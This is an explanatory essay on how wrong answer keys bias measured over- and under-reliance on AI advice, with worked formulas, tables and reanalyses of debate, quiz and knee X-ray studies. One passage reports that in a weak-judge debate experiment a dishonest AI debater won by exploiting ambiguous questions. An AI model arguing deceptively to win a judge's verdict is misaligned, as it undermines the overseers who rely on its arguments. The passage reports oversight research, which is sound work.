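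*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* partly addresses this problem. It compares how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information, and measures any mistake by the payoff lost. If neither the person's own judgment nor the AI's advice carries any information about the answer, following the AI always, never or half the time will yield about the same payoff, so a high rate of following isn't a serious fault.

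The framework still needs a payoff, so the researcher has to choose one for contested items. She could use the share of experts who support each answer. A participant who follows the AI to an answer with 40 percent support, when the alternative has 60 percent, would then lose 0.2 points. One who follows it to an answer with 5 percent support, when the alternative has 95 percent, would lose 0.9. This separates siding with a substantial minority from accepting advice that almost every expert rejects, but it still penalises siding with a minority that is right, because it treats expert opinion as the standard.

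People tend to go along with an AI when they can't tell which answer is right. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people to check labels that marked shoppers' sentences as being about either a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", gave no real clue. One group saw ten such sentences, eight of them wrongly labeled, and agreed with 67 percent of the labels. Another group saw ten easy sentences, also with eight wrong labels, and agreed with only 21 percent. Several participants said they had sided with the given label when in doubt.

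The answer key in this experiment was reliable, because the researchers knew which product each shopper had been describing. The usual scoring would still count most of the agreement on the unclear sentences as over-reliance, even though those sentences gave participants no reason to disagree. Papenmeier and colleagues' results suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they have some way to recognise it.

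For personal and moral advice, researchers can check whether the advice fits the values of the person who takes it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and reasons match their own in different ways. It also cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Someone might therefore accept a decision she likes even though she would reject the AI's reasons for it if she examined them. A researcher could detect this without deciding which decision was right.

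On other contested questions, certainty may be the most useful thing to measure. Suppose a participant gives an answer a probability of 55 percent, then raises it to 95 percent after talking to the AI, while specialists remain divided 60–40. She has probably become too sure, whichever answer she chose. Her confidence could be justified if she has heard a decisive argument that most of the specialists haven't, but researchers can't tell from the spread of the specialists' answers whether she has.

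## How can following a correct AI be scored as over-reliance?

Suppose a researcher puts the ampule question from Humanity's Last Exam into a hidden-truth study. The keyed answer is that a single-dose ampule stays usable for one hour after puncture, but FutureHouse concluded that the contents must be used immediately. A participant first answers "one hour" because she once saw the same misleading slide as the question's writer. The AI answers "immediately" and explains that the one-hour limit applies to vials. She finds this convincing and switches to the AI's answer.

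When the answer key is wrong, a participant who corrects her mistake by following the AI can be scored as over-relying on it. Her first answer matches the key, but the AI's advice and her final answer don't, so the study records that she gave up a correct answer for bad advice. Researchers usually treat this pattern as the clearest evidence of over-reliance, because the participant seems to have known the answer before the AI misled her.

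One trial like this matters little among hundreds. The error in a study's results depends on how many of the AI's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the answer key.

### How much of the "wrong" advice is right?

The earlier formula for lost points also applies to the AI's advice. Let *w* be the share of apparently wrong advice that is in fact right, and let *a* and *s* now be the AI's true and scored accuracy. If the AI's errors are independent of the key's, then

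w = ae / (1 − s)

If each question has four options and 10 percent of the key's answers are wrong, *w* is 19 percent for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and 66 percent for one that is right 95 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong but the AI is right 99 percent of the time, *w* is 83 percent.

In the 95 percent case, the AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 95 where the key is wrong. About 48 of its 50 wrong answers also differ from the key. The study therefore scores about 143 answers as wrong, although 95 of them are right.

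As a rule of thumb, when the key and the AI have the same error rate, about half of the advice the key marks wrong is right. A key with 1 percent errors is excellent by the standards of the audited tests, but with a 99 percent accurate AI, about half of the advice it marks wrong would still be right. The problem therefore grows as AI systems improve.

Researchers can't avoid this problem by choosing questions that make the AI look less accurate. Recchia and colleagues, for example, chose each participant's four questions so that the AI's answer matched the key on exactly three. Suppose another team does this with an AI that is 95 percent accurate and a key that is wrong on 10 percent of questions. The team has to draw a quarter of its trials from questions where the AI and the key disagree, and the AI is right on 66 percent of those. The AI would appear to be right on 75 percent of the trials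 but would actually be right on about 91 percent.

All these figures assume that the AI is equally likely to be right whether the key is right or wrong. If the key's errors are concentrated on hard questions, where the AI is also wrong more often, fewer of the AI answers marked wrong will actually be right.

### What happens to the measured rates?

Suppose a participant follows right advice 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 40 percent of the time, whether or not the key is right. Her true over-reliance is 40 percent. In the 95 percent case, the study mixes the two kinds of advice and measures

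0.66 × 90% + 0.34 × 40% ≈ 73%

She seems to accept nearly three quarters of the bad advice she gets, and most of what she accepted was good.

| Wrong keys (e) | AI's true accuracy (a) | "Wrong" advice that is right (w) | Measured over-reliance (true rate 40%) | Measured under-reliance (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 19% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 95% | 66% | 73% | 10.1% |
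| 1% | 99% | 50% | 65% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 99% | 83% | 82% | 10.0% |

Measured under-reliance barely changes because a good AI gives so much advice that matches the key, and very little of it is wrong. Wrong advice matches the key only when the key itself is wrong and the AI picks the keyed answer. When the AI is 95 percent accurate, that happens on fewer than two of every 1,000 questions, while 857 pieces of advice match the key. The advice that doesn't match the key includes 95 right answers and only 48 real mistakes.

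The bias is largest for the people who judge advice best. A participant who always followed right advice and never followed wrong advice would have a true over-reliance rate of zero but a measured rate of 66 percent. Someone who followed 90 percent of all advice without looking at it would be measured at 90 percent, which is their true rate. The measured difference between them would be 24 points instead of 90.

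*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes between the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. A faulty answer key would mostly distort the measurement of the second. The participant in the table's third row follows the AI on 87.5 percent of all trials regardless of the key, but the faulty key reduces the measured gap between how often she follows good and bad advice from its true value of 50 percentage points to 17.

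This can lead researchers to recommend the wrong remedy. Suppose they test two warnings in the 95 percent case. The first teaches people to spot the AI's errors. They follow wrong advice 20 percent of the time instead of 40, and still follow right advice 90 percent of the time. Measured over-reliance falls from 73 to 66 percent. The second only makes people suspicious. They still follow wrong advice 40 percent of the time, but follow right advice only 70 percent of the time. Measured over-reliance falls from 73 to 60 percent, so the useless warning appears to reduce over-reliance about twice as much as the useful one.

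The harm would show up in under-reliance, which rises from 10 to 30 percent with the second warning. But studies don't always report under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only eight measured it, compared with 13 that measured over-reliance.

### Does it help to use the participant's first answer?

Many recent experiments use a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers trials where the participant starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers trials where she starts out right and the AI is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* names the four possible outcomes:

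| | Participant switches to the AI's answer | Participant keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, the AI is right | Correct AI reliance (CAIR) | Incorrect self-reliance (ISR) |
| She is right, the AI is wrong | Over-reliance (OR) | Correct self-reliance (CSR) |

The two measures are then

RAIR = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR)

RSR = CSR / (CSR + OR)

Both measures equal 1 for a participant who always takes good advice and always resists bad advice. Each sum runs over all trials. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines every term in these sums by comparison with the ground-truth label, so "right" again means "matches the answer key".

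Participants in that study judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, so each question had two possible answers. If the label on a review is wrong, each outcome in the table swaps with the other one in its column. A participant who was wrong and took the AI's correct advice moves from CAIR to OR. One who was wrong and ignored correct advice moves from ISR to CSR, so her mistake counts as justified trust in her own judgment. One who rightly resisted the AI moves from CSR to ISR, and one whom the AI misled moves from OR to CAIR.

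With more than two options, some of these trials count toward neither RAIR nor RSR. If a participant first picks B, the AI correctly answers A and the keyed answer is C, both the participant and the AI count as wrong, so the trial is left out. A key error creates a false case of over-reliance only if the participant's first answer matches the key's wrong answer, as in the ampule example.

This requirement gives RSR some protection. The next table compares three ways of choosing which trials to count. It again uses the 95 percent accurate AI, with four options and 10 percent of the key wrong, and assumes that participants working alone are right 60 percent of the time. To isolate the effect of which trials are counted, it also assumes that people follow right advice 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 40 percent of the time under each rule.

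| Trials counted, out of 1,000 | Advice really wrong | Advice really right | Measured over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with advice that differs from the key | 48 | 95 | 73% |
| Only those where the first answer also differs from the AI's | 42 | 38 | 64% |
| Only those where the first answer matches the key (RSR) | 27 | 13 | 56% |

The first row is the older rule, which ignores the participant's first answer. If the key is wrong, this rule counts even a participant who knew the right answer from the start as having followed bad advice. The second row is the rule Srinivasan and Thomason used. The third row gives the most accurate figure, but that figure is still 56 percent when true over-reliance is 40 percent.

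RSR loses most of its protection when participants tend to share the question writer's mistake. Suppose they start with the keyed answer on half of the wrongly keyed questions, as they might if the error is a popular misconception. This would add about 48 false cases to the 27 real ones, and measured over-reliance would rise to 71 percent. RAIR stays close to its true value of 90 percent in both versions, for the same reason that under-reliance does.

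### What if the AI makes the same mistake as the key?

The opposite happens when the AI makes the same mistake as the answer key. The study then counts the AI's wrong advice as right, so a participant who accepts it counts as relying on the AI appropriately. If she gave up a correct answer to follow the advice, the study records that she corrected a mistake. If she rejects the advice, she counts as under-reliant.

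In an extreme case, the AI is right on 95 percent of the correctly keyed questions and repeats the keyed answer on all of the wrongly keyed ones. On 1,000 questions with 100 wrong keys, it gives wrong advice 145 times. Scoring against the key identifies only 45 of these answers as bad advice, because the other 100 match the key.

Whether this lowers the measured rate depends on how convincing the shared mistakes are. If people accept 40 percent of all wrong advice, whatever its source, the study still reports 40 percent, but it misses more than two thirds of the cases. It also counts as under-reliance the 60 times people rightly rejected a shared mistake, which raises measured under-reliance from 10 to 15 percent.

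But a mistake that took in both the writer and the AI will probably also take in a participant who knows less than either. If she accepts these mistakes 90 percent of the time and the AI's other mistakes 40 percent of the time, her true over-reliance is 74 percent:

(100 × 90% + 45 × 40%) / 145 ≈ 74%

The study still reports 40 percent. A low rate of over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that people can resist bad advice, unless the researchers know that the AI and the answer key don't tend to be wrong in the same way.

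In some experiments, the AI shares the answer key's errors by design. According to Raees and Papangelis, seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Srinivasan and Thomason did so in their main studies. Their program drew a confidence level for each problem, then gave the keyed answer with that probability and another option otherwise. Such an assistant gets its "correct" answers from the key, so it repeats the key's mistakes whenever it is meant to be right.

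This limits how much a wrong key can inflate measured over-reliance. When a question has two options, as in Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, advice that the researchers intended to be wrong is right exactly when the key is wrong, so *w* equals *e*, however accurate the simulated AI is meant to be. If 10 percent of the key were wrong, true over-reliance of 40 percent would be measured as 45 percent, far below the 73 percent in the earlier example. Measured under-reliance would also rise, from 10 to 15 percent, because a tenth of the advice intended to be good would be bad. The real error rate is probably much lower than 10 percent, because the science questions came from school exams and Srinivasan and Thomason reviewed them by hand.

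### What do pay and feedback reward?

The answer key affects people's scores, and it can also affect how they behave if researchers use it to pay them or to tell them how they did.

Srinivasan and Thomason paid people who answered the science questions $1.00 for taking part and $0.10 for each correct final answer, so the bonus for 30 problems could be three times the basic pay. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and whether they and the AI had chosen it, then rated their trust in the AI. If the answer key was wrong, a participant who switched to the AI's correct answer would lose 10 cents and be told, falsely, that the AI was wrong.

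Pay alone probably does little harm, because a participant who doesn't know which keys are wrong has the best chance of earning the bonus if she gives the answer she thinks is true. Feedback is riskier because it can change what she does next. The doctors in the same study rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust in it was low, compared with 40 percent at other times. If false feedback lowers trust, people may reject good advice on later questions whose keys are correct. This under-reliance would be real, and correcting the key afterwards wouldn't remove it.

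Few sessions would escape. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong and a session has 30 randomly chosen problems, the chance that a participant gets false feedback at least once is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Nobody seems to know how much a single false report matters. It might have a large effect early in a session, when people have little other evidence about the AI, and hardly any after 25 accurate reports.

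Feedback can also teach people to predict the key instead of the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* made this the explicit goal. Human judges read arguments about a story they couldn't see, and the researchers asked them to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges learned that answer after each debate. They earned an hourly wage whatever they did, but competed on a leaderboard with the score

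score = log₂(probability given to the keyed answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

This kind of score normally rewards people for reporting what they believe about the answer, but with a faulty key it rewards them for reporting what they believe about the key. Suppose a judge always knows the true answer and 10 percent of the keys are wrong. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, she averages −0.68 if she gives the true answer a probability of 99 percent, and −0.47 if she gives it 90 percent. The second score is better, so she does well to lower her confidence from certainty by exactly the key's error rate. If she can also guess which keys are wrong, she does even better by giving the wrong answer a high probability on those questions.

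The researchers acknowledge that debates in their experiment depend on what the question writer had in mind and what mistakes they might have made. They explained this to all the debaters and judges, so the contest was fair. But a person who asks an AI a real question wants the answer, and has no question writer to second-guess.

### Do debate experiments trace judges' mistakes to bad questions?

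Experiments on debate often include a condition called consultancy, in which a judge hears from one adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 percent of the time. That rate is close to a measure of over-reliance, and an error in the answer key would affect it in the same way. A consultant whose answer was scored as wrong would be defending the truth, and a judge who believed him would be counted as deceived.

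The researchers read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer and recorded the causes, including questions with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer in the key. They found such a fault in three of the 24 mistaken debates (13 percent) and one of the 25 mistaken consultancies (4 percent), too few to show that the two conditions differ.

A second check gives a larger figure. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated the keyed answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. They called it completely ambiguous 10 percent of the time and leaned towards incorrect 3 percent of the time. Counting each ambiguous question as half right, the researchers estimated that a judge could expect to score at most about 92.5 percent. Judges of human debates scored 84 percent, so doubtful keys could account for up to 7.5 of the 16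 points they lost, compared with only 2 based on the count of bad questions.

The first figure covers only definite faults, while most of the second comes from ambiguity. The researchers point out that the ceiling may be too low, because people could sometimes guess the intended answer to a bad question. Neither check would detect the opposite error, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches the key. The researchers looked for causes only where the judge's answer and the key differed.

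Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of their own experiment, which used the same collection of stories. Their judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 cases. The team read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and sorted the causes of these errors into 13 types. None of the types is a faulty question or answer key. The closest is a correct answer that the text only implies, so the reader has to make a large inference or a guess. The team found this in 14 percent of the mistaken debates and 4 percent of the mistaken consultancies.

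The lack of a category for bad questions may mean that there were none. Khan and colleagues had already filtered out questions that any unhurried reader disputed, and they reviewed the rest by hand for the human experiments. These checks are better than those in most studies, but they still miss errors that all the readers shared with the writer.

Ambiguity had a much larger role in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where the judges were AI models. The researchers examined 12 mistaken judgments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and 12 on ProntoQA, a set of logic exercises. In six of the TruthfulQA mistakes, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that supported its answer. Of the ProntoQA mistakes, 11 were logical errors by the judge and one was the honest debater's fault. The samples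 are small, but one would expect this contrast, since formal logic leaves little room for a second reading.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, an error in the answer key would affect how judges were classified as well as the final score. The team wrote a true and a false general position on each of ten technologies, and labeled judges "grounded" if they began with the true position and "erroneous" if they began with the false one. If the team had marked the wrong position as true, these labels would be reversed. A judge whom the debate had led away from the truth could then be counted as having corrected a mistake. The human judges made 507 decisions, or about 50 per technology, so one such error could affect about a tenth of the data.

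### Eleven decisions in a quiz tournament

The smaller a reported rate is, the fewer errors it takes to change it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. On the questions used to measure reliance, each team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent.

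Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of 1.7 percent and under-reliance of 3.9 percent. The over-reliance figure is the share of 666 initial answers scored as right that teams gave up for an AI answer scored as wrong, which is about 11 decisions. If the key and the team's initial answer were both wrong in six of those 11, and the AI was right, the true rate would be about 0.8 percent. The tournaments used 420 of these questions and recorded 1,440 decisions, more than three per question on average. Two wrong keys could therefore produce all six wrongly scored decisions, though only if every team began with the keyed wrong answer and then accepted the AI's right one.

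That would be somewhat unlikely. The questions were not multiple choice, so a team was unlikely to match a wrong key by chance. The AI systems were also less accurate than those in the earlier examples. A randomly chosen one was right 59.4 percent of the time, so if 2 percent of the keys were wrong, only about 3 percent of its apparent mistakes would be right answers. The result is fragile because over-reliance was so rare, not because key errors were likely to be common.

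There are some reasons to expect errors. The writers tried to make questions hard for both people and AI systems, and Humanity's Last Exam shows how rewarding writers when an AI fails can favour wrong keys. Gor and colleagues had two judges validate which answers were correct, and a third expert settled disagreements. The two judges agreed at least 95 percent of the time. If they judged all 1,440 decisions, as many as 72 could have needed the third expert, more than six times the number counted as over-reliance. Gor and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could realistically score zero on either measure, partly because some questions are incorrect or badly written.

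The choice of trials matters more here than the answer key does. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one of the two AI systems agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. In the other 62 cases, neither AI agreed, and teams gave up their right answer in eight of them (12.9 percent). With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 23 percent.

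The same restriction lowers under-reliance. When teams began with a wrong answer that neither AI supported, they failed to take an available right answer only 2.0 percent of the time. So over-reliance was more common than under-reliance in open conflicts with the AI. Gor and colleagues, however, conclude from the overall rates that under-reliance is the main problem, and they recommend designs that target it. Seven of the eight cases would have to be errors in the answer key to bring over-reliance below 2 percent. These counts are approximate, because the published totals for the two measures add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.

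## Has changing the key changed the findings of a real experiment?

Changing the key changed the findings of at least one real experiment. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026), Márton Baltay, Tamás Ilcsik and Márton Borbély asked high-school students to diagnose knee X-rays with and without an AI, and scored the diagnoses against the labels in a public collection. They then had doctors grade the same X-rays afresh, and rescored the students' diagnoses against those grades. Under the second key, the AI's measured benefit shrank, over-reliance fell by half, and a personality trait that had predicted poor accuracy no longer did. But much of the change came from X-rays that the doctors couldn't classify either way, and less came from labels that they reversed.

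### Fifty X-rays, graded twice

The 51 students were 15 to 18 years old and had no medical training. Each judged 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, in two sessions four weeks apart. They worked alone in one session and with the AI's help in the other, in random order. In the session with help, they first recorded their own diagnosis. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, a certainty score and a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced that diagnosis, and gave a final answer.

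The labels in the public collection follow the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from grade 0 (no osteoarthritis) to grade 4 (severe). The team counted grade 0 as negative and grades 2 to 4 as positive. They left out grade 1, which is doubtful, and chose 25 negative and 25 positive images. They had trained the AI on other images from the same collection, and they picked these 50 so that it would make enough mistakes to study. By the original labels, the AI was right on 35 images (70 percent), missed the disease on eight and wrongly reported it on seven.

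Early analysis showed that the labels, the AI and the students as a group disagreed systematically on some images. So the team recruited a radiologist and two radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) to grade all 50 images independently. The three didn't see the old labels or the answers from the AI and the students. If they didn't all place an image on the same side, they settled its grade in a meeting.

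| Original label | New grade: negative | New grade: indeterminate | New grade: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Positive (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel reversed five labels, all from negative to positive, and gave 23 images a grade of 1 (doubtful). The main analysis under the new key excluded those 23 because neither "yes" nor "no" could be scored as correct.

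### Where the AI's benefit went

Students were right 60.4 percent of the time alone and 65.3 percent with the AI when scored against the original labels. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about two experiments in 1,000 (p = 0.002). When scored against the new key on the 27 remaining images, they were right 78.4 percent of the time alone and 80.8 percent with the AI, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.178).

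Most of the rise in scores came from the choice of images, not the new key. With the AI's help, students matched the original labels on 65 percent of the full set but on about 77 percent of the 27 images. The much higher scores also don't mean that the new key uncovered hidden skill. Of the 27 images, 21 are positive, so someone who answered "osteoarthritis" every time without looking would score 77.8 percent, the majority-class baseline. Students working alone scored less than a percentage point above this baseline, and the AI's score equals it exactly.

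Most of the AI's benefit came from the 23 images that the panel judged indeterminate. Students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the team could count how often they changed their minds. By the original labels, students changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 125. The indeterminate images accounted for 90 of those 125. On these images, the AI was moving students towards the collection's label, although the panel thought the X-rays didn't support a definite one.

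So excluding images changed the result more than correcting labels did. The study measures the AI's effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the AI's help multiplied the odds of a right answer. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Images and key | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, original labels | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| The 27 retained, original labels | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| The 27 retained, new key | 1.16 | 0.178 |
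| All 50, new key, indeterminate images count as negative | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, new key, indeterminate images count as positive | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 images, the effect was already non-significant under the original labels, and the new labels barely moved it.

The result in the third row is consistent with the AI having helped. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.93 to 1.45, includes the original estimate of 1.23, and the study was less able to detect an effect with about half as many images. Two other tests found a significant gain under the new key, one comparing each student's two sessions (p = 0.037) and the other comparing diagnoses before and after the AI's advice (p = 0.046).

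The AI's benefit appears even larger in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive images and the share of negative images that a person gets right. Someone who always answers "osteoarthritis" therefore scores only 50 percent. Balanced accuracy rose by 4.9 points with the AI under the original labels and by 4.6 points under the new key, from 76.4 to 81.0 percent. But half of the score under the new key depends on only six negative images, and the AI happened to be right on all six.

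The last two rows of the table are better evidence that the key matters, because they keep all 50 images and change only the labels. Both estimates are lower than the original, and one is almost exactly 1. The size of the AI's benefit therefore depends heavily on how a researcher labels 23 images that three doctors couldn't classify.

### The change in over-reliance

Baltay and colleagues report over-reliance as a share of all trials with AI help, including those where the AI was right. This share can fall just because the AI was wrong less often. The more usual measure divides it by the share of those trials on which the AI was wrong.

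| Images and key | Over-reliance, share of all trials | Images on which the AI was wrong | Over-reliance, share of AI-wrong trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, original labels | 15.6% | 15 of 50 | 52% |
| The 27 retained, original labels | 11.4% | 7 of 27 | 44% |
| The 27 retained, new key | 7.8% | 6 of 27 | 35% |

Over-reliance halved on the study's own measure and fell by a third, from 52 to 35 percent, on the more common one. About half of the fall came from dropping the indeterminate images and the rest from relabelling.

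The relabelling changed only five images, all from negative to positive. On three of them, the AI had said "positive", so the 101 trials in which students agreed with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, the AI had said "negative", making the same mistake as the original label if the panel is right. The 51 trials in which students agreed with it changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance. Overall, there were 50 fewer cases of over-reliance out of 1,377 trials.

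The old key also inflated the rate at which students followed wrong advice. On the four images where the AI is wrong under both keys, students followed it in 56 of 204 trials, or 27 percent. On the three images where it is wrong only under the old key, they followed it in 101 of 153, or 66 percent. The old key combined the two groups, for a rate of 44 percent. If the panel is right, students followed good advice much more often than bad, and the old key counted both as following wrong advice.

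Seven images are too few to show that students could tell good advice from bad in general. The study also uses the older scoring rule, which ignores the first answer, so some of the 101 agreements must have come from students who thought they saw osteoarthritis for themselves.

Baltay and colleagues had expected the AI to repeat the original labels' errors, because they had trained it on the same collection, but they found no sign of this. The AI matched the original label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61 percent), and on 18 of the other 22 (82 percent). The test is weak, because the team had chosen the images to give the AI a fixed mix of errors.

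### What to do with 23 indeterminate images

With the indeterminate images left out, in every remaining case of over-reliance the AI missed the disease and the student accepted its negative result. The AI raised no false alarms on the six negative images, so the students had none to accept. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people are especially ready to believe an AI when it finds nothing wrong, though a reader could easily take it that way.

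The other two ways of handling the indeterminate images give quite different pictures.

| Indeterminate images | AI's accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Accepted a missed disease | Accepted a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 78% | 35% | 107 | 0 |
| Count as negative | 70% | 46% | 107 | 247 |
| Count as positive | 60% | 52% | 533 | 0 |

Most of the over-reliance consists of students accepting the AI's false alarms if grade 1 counts as negative, which the study describes as the conservative convention in clinics, but all of it consists of students accepting the AI's misses if grade 1 counts as positive. The students' behaviour is the same under either key, so Baltay and colleagues do not treat the direction of the errors as a finding about behaviour.

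The fall in over-reliance also depends on leaving these images out. As a share of all trials, over-reliance is 13.9 percent in the second row of the table, a little below the original 15.6 percent. In the third row it is 20.9 percent, so the students look more over-reliant under that version of the new key than under the original key.

In the second row, the AI's accuracy is also 70 percent, the same as under the original labels, even though the new key changed whether the AI was right on 14 of the 50 images. Seven of its answers went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. A researcher who compared only the AI's overall accuracy under the two keys would have found no difference and might not have looked further.

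Opposite changes also cancelled out in a larger set of medical labels. Five readers marked cell nuclei in breast-cancer images, first on their own and later with suggestions from an AI. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared both sets of labels with the fixed output of a different AI at 1,144 locations. The labels agreed with that output 54.7 percent of the time in both conditions. But of 5,188 labels that a reader had made under both conditions, 19.6 percent switched between agreeing and disagreeing, 515 in one direction and 503 in the other.

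The images came from only five patients. The unaided labels always came first, so the switches may reflect practice as much as the suggestions. Nobody in this study decided whether to take the second AI's advice. But if a reliance experiment used such labels as its key, a fifth of the trials could change category depending on which set of labels the researcher chose, while the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

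### Personality findings that changed sign

The students in the knee study also completed a 60-item personality questionnaire that measured five broad traits. More extraverted students were less accurate by the original labels (odds ratio 0.89). This result would have looked solid in an ordinary paper, because it remained significant after correction for testing six predictors (p = 0.016) and held up in several versions of the analysis.

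By the new key, the same students' extraversion was associated with slightly higher accuracy (odds ratio 1.13), but the association was no longer significant. The association with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, also reversed, from an odds ratio of 0.94 to 1.18, though neither was significant after correction. The new key also changed the result of a routine check on the design. Students did equally well in both sessions by the original labels, but worse in the second by the new key (p = 0.008).

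One possible explanation is that some students were more inclined than others to answer "osteoarthritis". Half the images were positive under the original labels, so this tendency would gain points on one half and lose them on the other. Of the 27 retained images, 21 were positive, so the same tendency would raise a student's score overall. Any trait correlated with it would then look more favourable under the new key.

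This would also explain why, under the new key, more neurotic students had lower rates of over-reliance (a correlation of −0.39, significant after correction). All the wrong advice left in that analysis was a mistaken "negative", and students inclined to answer "positive" would tend to reject it. The link between neuroticism and accuracy was at least as strong when students worked without the AI, so it probably has little to do with scepticism towards AI. Baltay and colleagues had predicted that more neurotic students would over-rely more, and they draw no conclusion about personality from any of these results.

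### How far the new panel agreed with itself

None of this shows that the new key is better than the old one. The three doctors often disagreed before they met, and the study measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of readers who gave an image the same grade. Chance agreement is the share expected if each reader had picked grades at random, in the proportions that the panel used overall. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two readers would match 25 percent of the time by chance but actually match 39 percent of the time, kappa is (0.39 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.19.

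The panel's kappa on the five-grade scale was 0.181, which researchers conventionally call slight agreement. It was 0.381 on the simpler question of which side of the boundary an image fell. It rises to 0.517 on the 27 retained images, but that figure overstates the panel's agreement because the team had removed the images that the doctors found hardest.

Other panels have agreed more closely. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites kappa values between 0.24 and 0.63 for chest X-rays and calls them low. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, another experiment on AI assistance, three specialists with more than 20 years' experience wrote the key and had a kappa of 0.925. This kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the knee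 panel's 0.181. The knee panel would also have scored higher with partial credit, since 84 percent of its grades were within one step of each other. But grade 0 counted as negative, grade 1 as indeterminate and grade 2 as positive, so a one-step difference could change an image's category.

The panel may also have tended to grade higher than the people who wrote the original labels. Its average grade was 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the collection, and such a tendency would move images from negative to positive even if no particular label was a mistake. All five reversals went in that direction, which is weak evidence of bias in the old labels. Even with no bias, five reversals would all go the same way about 6 percent of the time. The original negatives and positives also weren't equally likely to be reversed, because every negative was close to the boundary, while ten of the positives had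 grade 3 or 4.

The count of five reversals is also in doubt, because the doctors resolved their disagreements at the meeting by discussion, without a fixed rule. Some images with identical sets of initial grades therefore received different final grades. A different decision on one or two images could have changed the count, and with it the numbers of trials that changed category (101 and 51).

Kappa measures agreement between individual doctors, so it may understate how consistent the panel's verdicts were. A group's verdict is usually steadier than its members' opinions. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Majority votes were more consistent than individual readings for all six findings, and discussion improved consistency further for some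 of them. Baltay and colleagues had only one panel, so they couldn't check whether its verdicts were equally consistent.

The knee study therefore shows only that two expert-made keys led to different conclusions about the same decisions. This holds whichever key is closer to the truth.

### Other experiments with more than one key

Experiments that score people's decisions under two keys are hard to find, and not all of them show such large effects. Other studies come close by scoring an AI in more than one way. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) had 20 pathologists score 200 breast-cancer cases for HER2, a protein that guides the choice of treatment, with and without an AI. A panel of five other experts supplied the key, and the AI's measured accuracy depended strongly on which experts were on the panel.

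The pathologists also differed widely in how often they overrode the AI, and those who were more accurate on their own made better overrides. This may be evidence that skilled people know when to distrust an AI. The link could also partly reflect a scoring style shared with the panel, because a pathologist whose habits happened to match the panel's would do well on both measures.

A key can also move towards the AI if its writer sees the AI's answers. In Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on scales from 1 to 5, first without help and then after reading an AI's scores and reasons. A researcher set the key after reviewing the experts' unaided ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against that key, compared with 0.85 against the average of the experts' unaided ratings with the highest and lowest left out.

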